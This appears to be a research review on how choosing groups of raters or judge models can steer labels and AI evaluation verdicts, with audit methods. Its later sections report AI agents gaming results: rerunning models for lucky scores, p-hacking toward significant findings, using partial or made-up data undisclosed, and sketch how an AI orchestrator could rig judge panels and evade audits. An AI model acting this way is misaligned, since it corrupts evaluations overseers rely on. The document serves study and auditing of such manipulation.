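Their first theorem concerns raters who compare options in pairs. For example, suppose 27 raters judge three answers, A, B and C. Seven rank them A, B, C, and four raters hold each of the other five possible orders. If everyone compares every pair, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 15 votes to 12. If each rater instead compares only one pair, with nine raters per pair, the collector can decide the winner of each comparison by choosing which raters compare which pair. The collector can reverse the whole ranking, with each reversed pair decided by 6 votes to 3, or create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

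More generally, with *s* options there are *d* = *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs. Let *L* be *d*/2, rounded up. The theorem gives a fixed set of

*d*(4*L* + 1)

raters for which the collector can obtain any pattern of pairwise winners, as long as each rater compares the same number of pairs and that number is less than *d*. So even if all 27 raters compare two of the three pairs, the collector can reverse every result, by 10 votes to 8. It is not enough that almost every opinion reaches the tally.

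The full electorate in this construction is almost evenly divided, so a few missing votes can matter a lot. A clear majority is harder to reverse. A collector who uses nine of the 27 raters needs at least five who hold the minority view to reverse a comparison, so they cannot reverse a lead of 23 to 4.

With real data, the collector's options depend on the quotas and on how many raters gave the label the collector wants. In both DICES-350 splits, the collector could have given any single training conversation either a safe or an unsafe majority. In the DICES-990 designs, 30 of 144 conversations in one and 87 of 432 in the other could not receive an unsafe majority, because too few raters in the required groups had judged them unsafe.

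#### Reassigning raters compared with changing votes

Someone who can alter the records could flip votes instead of moving raters. Liu and colleagues compared the fewest flipped votes with the fewest new rater–item pairs needed to produce the same majorities. An exchange between two raters counts as two new pairs.

Reassigning raters can require far more changes than flipping votes. The paper's second theorem gives cases with 3*m* raters and 3*m* items, for any *m* of at least two, where flipping three votes is enough but honest reassignment takes 3*m* new rater-item pairs. With 30 raters and 30 items, that means 30 new pairs. The target in these cases needs every supportive judgment the raters can provide. Moving a supporter to an item that lacks one therefore leaves another item short of support, so another supporter has to move there, and so on through all the groups of items.

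A third theorem shows that the collector can avoid such chains by starting from one of the assignments built for the pairwise comparisons above. Reassignment then never takes more than twice as many changes as flipping votes.

The DICES data looked more like this favourable case. Of the 120 problems the researchers set, 29 were impossible and four required no change. In the other 87, reassignment required between one and two times as many new rater-conversation pairs as flipping required changed votes. Changing the majority on one conversation always took exactly twice as many, but changing several together could take proportionally fewer. Reversing 12 majorities in the first DICES-350 split took 17 new pairs, compared with 16 flipped votes, because moving a rater to restore one workload often helped with another conversation.

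These calculations assume that the collector knows all the judgments. When the researchers allowed 63 of the 312 pairs in the same split to change, a collector with full knowledge gained 63 unsafe judgments, and the trained models went from flagging none of the test conversations to flagging 94 percent of them. A collector who used predictions from past judgments gained only nine. The steered assignment in the main experiment had replaced almost all of the original pairs. A limit on changes to an existing schedule would therefore hamper a collector who has to rely on past judgments.

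Controlling the majorities does not give full control of the model either, because one set of parameters has to fit every item. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that must give two items the same score. If the panels' averages are 2/3 and 0, the best single score is 1/3. The model then classifies both items as safe, although two thirds of the first panel rated its item unsafe.

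### From recorded judgments to live collection

Liu and colleagues selected from judgments that people had already made instead of collecting new ones. This let them compare many assignments of the same raters, but it also avoided some difficulties of a real project. Raters may leave, tire or change their standards, any of which would make their past judgments a poorer guide.

The collector also had many past judgments from each rater. In the DICES-350 designs it had 100 per rater and assigned only three new ones, and on Road it had 288 and assigned 18. A company that employs the same annotators for months could have records of this size. In the prediction contest, the irony dataset averaged about 120 training ratings per annotator, but the sarcasm dataset averaged only 29. A project that recruits new people for each batch would give the collector few past judgments to use.

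Each condition had only two or three training runs. The Road effects had the same direction in all three runs. The reported intervals account for variation between runs and between test items, but they hold the raters fixed, so they do not show how much the results would change with a different 48 or 104 people.

The DICES results also depend on which conversations receive the unsafe judgments. In the larger DICES-990 design, Liu and colleagues created controls by choosing other raters, so that the same set of panel averages was attached to different conversations. The steered models' flag rate was 17 percentage points higher than the controls', although both had trained on the same number of unsafe judgments. A collector who maximises that number is therefore pursuing a target only loosely connected to the model's decisions.

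Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on new material. The researchers applied the DICES-990 models to 4,096 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The collector had tried to increase flagging in both designs. Compared with the two original neutral assignments, steering increased flagging by 6.45 percentage points (3.55 to 8.63) in the smaller design but reduced it by 7.66 points (3.38 to 14.56) in the larger one.

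## What a designer or an AI system would need to exploit the grouping

The collector in the DICES and Road experiments worked from past judgments and had to fix every panel before anyone judged the new items. Others who choose the groups may know less, or may see all the votes before grouping the raters. How much they can gain depends on when they act, what they know by then and how much of the grouping they control.

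### Before and after the votes

In the nine-vote example, a chooser who sees the votes first can always make A win, and one who knows nothing about them succeeds 21 percent of the time. A nearly correct prediction may help surprisingly little. Suppose the chooser names four likely A voters and is right about three of them. If the chooser puts two of the four in one group and two in another, A wins only 20 percent of the time. One pair contains the mistake, and A wins that group only if its third member is the overlooked A voter. A chooser who expects one mistake can raise A's chance to 30 percent by putting three of the four in one group and the fourth in another.

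Whoever chooses the groups can rearrange them after the votes are in only if nobody has fixed them beforehand. Otherwise they have to predict the votes, which works best when voting patterns repeat, as with near-copies of one model or people who belong to stable political camps.

### Three kinds of chooser

| Chooser | What it controls | What it may know | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The number, sizes and members of all the groups, and often the voting rule | Past votes, demographics, model families | Usually before the votes, but may be able to rerun the system afterwards |
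| Outside contributor | Its own group, or those of a few accounts, models or training examples | Its own vote, and perhaps how each group tends to vote | When joining, or between rounds |
| AI orchestrator | Which agents work together and which judges see which answers | Past results, and each answer as it arrives | Before, during or after the vote |

The designer has the most control over the grouping but can give it up, for example by having a random shuffle or a published hash function assign the groups. A designer who keeps the right to redefine the groups later is much better able to steer the result. With the nine judge models, someone who had seen the votes could choose between grouping by company and grouping by similar errors.

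An outside contributor can usually decide only where to go. Lev and Lewenberg (2019), in *Reverse Gerrymandering*, study this situation, in which the groups stay in place and the members move. In their example, ten developers work in three units of three or four people. Each unit builds its product with its most popular technology, and a tie produces a hybrid. Three developers favour machine learning (M), four favour game theory (G) and three favour logic (L):

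| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Products for M | Products for G | Products for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | M, M, G, L | G, G, L | M, G, L | 1⅓ | 1⅓ | ⅓ |
| An L supporter moves from unit 1 to unit 3 | M, M, G | G, G, L | M, G, L, L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A G supporter moves from unit 3 to unit 1 | M, M, G, G | G, G, L | M, L, L | ½ | 1½ | 1 |

The first move shifts a person whose vote was wasted to a unit where it breaks a tie. The second does the same for game theory, at the expense of machine learning. Lev and Lewenberg prove that if the size limits differ by only one person, as they do here, such moves eventually stop in three of the four versions of their model. With looser limits, people may keep moving in a cycle.

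A lone contributor may still achieve little, because one move from the 3, 1, 0 split produces at most a tie. If the group sizes are fixed, the contributor also needs someone to trade places with. A person with several accounts, or a company that enters several models, has more options.

An AI orchestrator can have the same control over the grouping as a designer. It recruits the agents and reads their answers as they arrive, so it may decide which answers to combine first after seeing them, which a designer may be unable to do. It can also call in more agents or repeat a round. A developer can remove much of this discretion by fixing the branches in code or by having each branch forward its counts to a fixed rule.

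### One grouping for many items

A chooser who must use the same groups for every item has less control than one who can regroup each time. Suppose nine raters form the groups {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and A has four supporters on each of four items:

| A's supporters | In {1, 3, 5} | In {2, 4, 6} | In {7, 8, 9} | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
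| 1, 3, 7, 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | B |

On the last item, three of A's supporters are in one group, where two would have been enough. None of the 280 ways to form three groups of three makes A win all four items. But a chooser who can regroup for the last item can make A win it with the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 7} and {6, 8, 9}.

The freedom to choose group sizes would also be enough. With the groups {1}, {3, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 6, 8, 9}, A wins all four items without any regrouping, partly because rater 1, who always supports A, is a group of one.

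Keeping the groups fixed limits a designer more as items are added. Suppose four random raters support A on each item. Under the best single division into threes, A usually wins six or seven of ten items, but only about 33 of 100. Regrouping the raters for each item lets A win every time. But if the same four raters support A on every item, one well-chosen grouping is enough for A to win them all. Fixed groups therefore protect a panel much better when its disagreements shift from item to item than when its raters always split the same way.

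### Who may decide how to group

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the combined values of a whole society. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts the ways to rig such a system by which decision they affect, and by whether they happen while people design the system or while they use it:

| Decision | Example in design | Example in use |
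|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose values count | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement: how the system learns those values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation: how the system combines them | Gerrymander | None |

Baum calls any action a manipulation if it changes the combined values in a way that suits whoever takes it, including harmless and admirable actions such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's right to vote. Baum treats gerrymandering as a design decision because any change in how values are combined counts as a change to the design. Lev and Lewenberg's developers could fill the empty cell, since they change the combined result by moving between units while the rules stay the same.

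A designer can rig the system with a defensible method. Baum points out that several ways of combining values may each be defensible, and that a designer can try to work out which one gives the preferred result and then adopt it. Outsiders can get the same effect by hacking the system or by deceiving or pressuring its designers.

Baum also argues that nobody can settle these design decisions by consulting society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those values are. Suppose the nine voters vote on whether to use the groups with the 2, 2, 0 split, and everyone supports whichever method helps their side. The result will favor whichever method is used to count the votes. In a pooled vote, the five B supporters reject the groups, but in a vote by groups, the four A supporters win two groups out of three and keep them.

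Some groupings may still be better than others. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging such choices, and that they could limit how much they leave to society's combined values. When Baum wrote, AI systems of this kind were uncommon and were used mainly for research.

### What AI agents have done so far

Programs can choose groups that favour a result. Drawing favourable districts on a network of voters is NP-complete, but Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein (2018) found in *Gerrymandering Over Graphs* that a simple greedy algorithm did quite well in simulations. For judge models, *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a way to use a limited set of past results to choose a panel for each type of item. A judge that is unreliable overall can still be included for the items where it helps. The method aims for accuracy at a reasonable cost,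 but an orchestrator could use similar records to look for judges that tend to prefer a particular answer.

The choice of judges can matter even without such records. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used four judge models, each of which also took the test. In 318 runs, one of the judges scored its own behaviour. Excluding that judge changed six decisions, all from "safe" to "misaligned". An agent that could put itself on its own panel would therefore have gained a small advantage.

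The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether agents tend to favour a result when they are free to choose. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) gave language-model agents personalities and let them pick partners. Conscientious agents mostly recruited vigilant and open partners instead of other conscientious ones. This shows a preference about teammates, but the agents had no particular verdict to promote.

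Directly instructing an AI system to favor a hypothesis does not always work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents by telling them to select the result closest to a hypothesis from several defensible analyses. One agent complied only when it stated its verdict. The other's share of significant positive results fell from 15.8 to 5.0 percent.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found that asking for an interesting result had a much larger effect. They gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test chosen in advance would have given a significant result about 5 percent of the time, but the agents reported one between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Agents in such studies can choose which variables or which part of the population to analyse, and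 looking at the data before choosing is enough to distort the result, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. On real survey data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two older systems that carry out whole research projects. The AI Scientist v2 picked datasets from the easiest of five levels 18.0 percent of the time when it had no earlier scores, and 47.1 percent when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up data, without disclosing it in the paper. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the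 flattering measures.

The closest available evidence comes from how AI agents behaved during real research. Anthropic had Claude agents search for training methods that would make other models safer, then checked their work for cheating. The check confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same model again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic did not report any of the 39 as its best. It is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning.

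Repeating a run and keeping the best score, as these agents did, resembles trying several hash functions and keeping the one that gives the desired answer, although the agents did not regroup anything. There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent deliberately choosing how to group raters, data or models to change a verdict. Such a case would be easy to miss, since none of these studies looked for one and a developer might mention it only in the long safety report that accompanies a new model.

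### Comparing the grouping with the alternatives

An auditor can test whether a grouping gave an unusual result by recomputing the outcome under other groupings. Researchers who study electoral districts call this ensemble analysis. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) traces the use of computers to draw random districts back to the 1960s. For raters or models, the check has four steps:

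1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the number of items that A won, before looking at any alternatives.
2. Keeping every vote and every group size the same, the auditor lists all the possible partitions. If there are too many, the auditor draws a large random sample by shuffling the raters and cutting the list into groups.
3. The auditor applies the original voting rule to each partition.
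4. The result is the share of partitions, including the actual one, that favour A at least as much as the actual one does.

In the four-item example, the actual grouping makes A win three items. Across all 280 partitions, A wins an average of 0.86 items, and eight partitions, or 2.9 percent, do as well as the actual one. A win on a single item could not be this unusual, because 60 of the 280 partitions, or 21 percent, make A win it. With a larger panel, the auditor might draw 9,999 random partitions and find that 24 of them favour A at least as much as the actual partition does. Counting the actual partition, that is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25 percent.

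An auditor should measure the outcome that people care about. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) explains that an extreme number of districts won is easy to interpret, but an extreme value on a more indirect measure of unfairness may not mean that any party won an unusual number of seats. An auditor who tries many measures will also find some that look extreme by chance.

Random groupings of raters are easier to sample than random electoral maps because raters in a group don't have to be neighbours. A plain shuffle gives every partition the same chance. For maps, *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) studies how hard it is to draw random samples with connected districts, and warns against fully trusting outlier analysis yet. If the real groups of raters had to follow a rule, such as two women on each panel, the alternatives must follow it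 too. That leaves a loophole, because someone may have chosen the rule itself to favour A.

#### Unusual results and honest reasons

An unusual result does not prove that anyone intended it. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* says only that an extreme outlier may indicate that the mapmaker had a goal beyond the stated legal criteria. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) points out that the method does not assume honest mapmakers draw maps at random. A designer who groups raters by language to protect a minority will often get a result that random groups almost never produce, and so will Polis, which forms its groups from the votes. Whether such a grouping is justified depends on the reasons for it, which the check does not measure.

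A rigged grouping can also pass this check. Suppose a chooser can regroup nine raters for each of 100 items, and A has four supporters on every item. With random groups, A would win about 21 items. The chooser could make A win all 100, but could instead stop at 28, which is not among the most extreme 5 percent of random results. A chooser who knows that an auditor will use this check can run it first to make sure the grouping passes.

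If an AI agent chose the groups, an auditor may be able to run the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues do this for data analysis by resetting the agent, giving it random parts of the data and recording how often it picks its original analysis again. Suppose it does so on 30 percent of all parts, but on 60 percent of those where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it originally did. The second rate is twice the first, so the correction doubles a reported *p*-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5 percent.

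An auditor could test an orchestrator similarly by giving it the same nine answers with A and B exchanged. If it changes the groups so that A wins both times, its grouping depends on which answer benefits. This test shows only how the orchestrator behaves, and it works only if the auditor has the orchestrator's model, instructions and tools.

#### The records an audit needs

For a single item with two options, an auditor can calculate how often random groups would give the same winner from the total votes for each option and the group sizes. For one grouping used on many items, the auditor needs to know how each rater voted on each item and who was in which group. Group verdicts alone are not enough in either case. If group members discuss their answers, the auditor needs the votes from before the discussion, because people might have changed their minds differently in different groups.

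The auditor also needs to know the rule for ties, any restrictions on the groups, and when the chooser fixed them. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the assignment rules, what information the collector could see, and how many judgments each person gave. For an AI agent, the full logs can matter more than the finished report. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for flaws in automated research. It classified 51 percent of cases correctly from the paper alone, little better than guessing, and 74 percent with the logs and code.

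Some alternatives cannot be recomputed from any records. If only three people out of a hundred judge each chatbot response, for example, nobody knows what the other 97 would have said. In a live project, the organisation would have to collect extra judgments from several sets of neutrally chosen panels, or limit the collector from the start by reserving some assignments.
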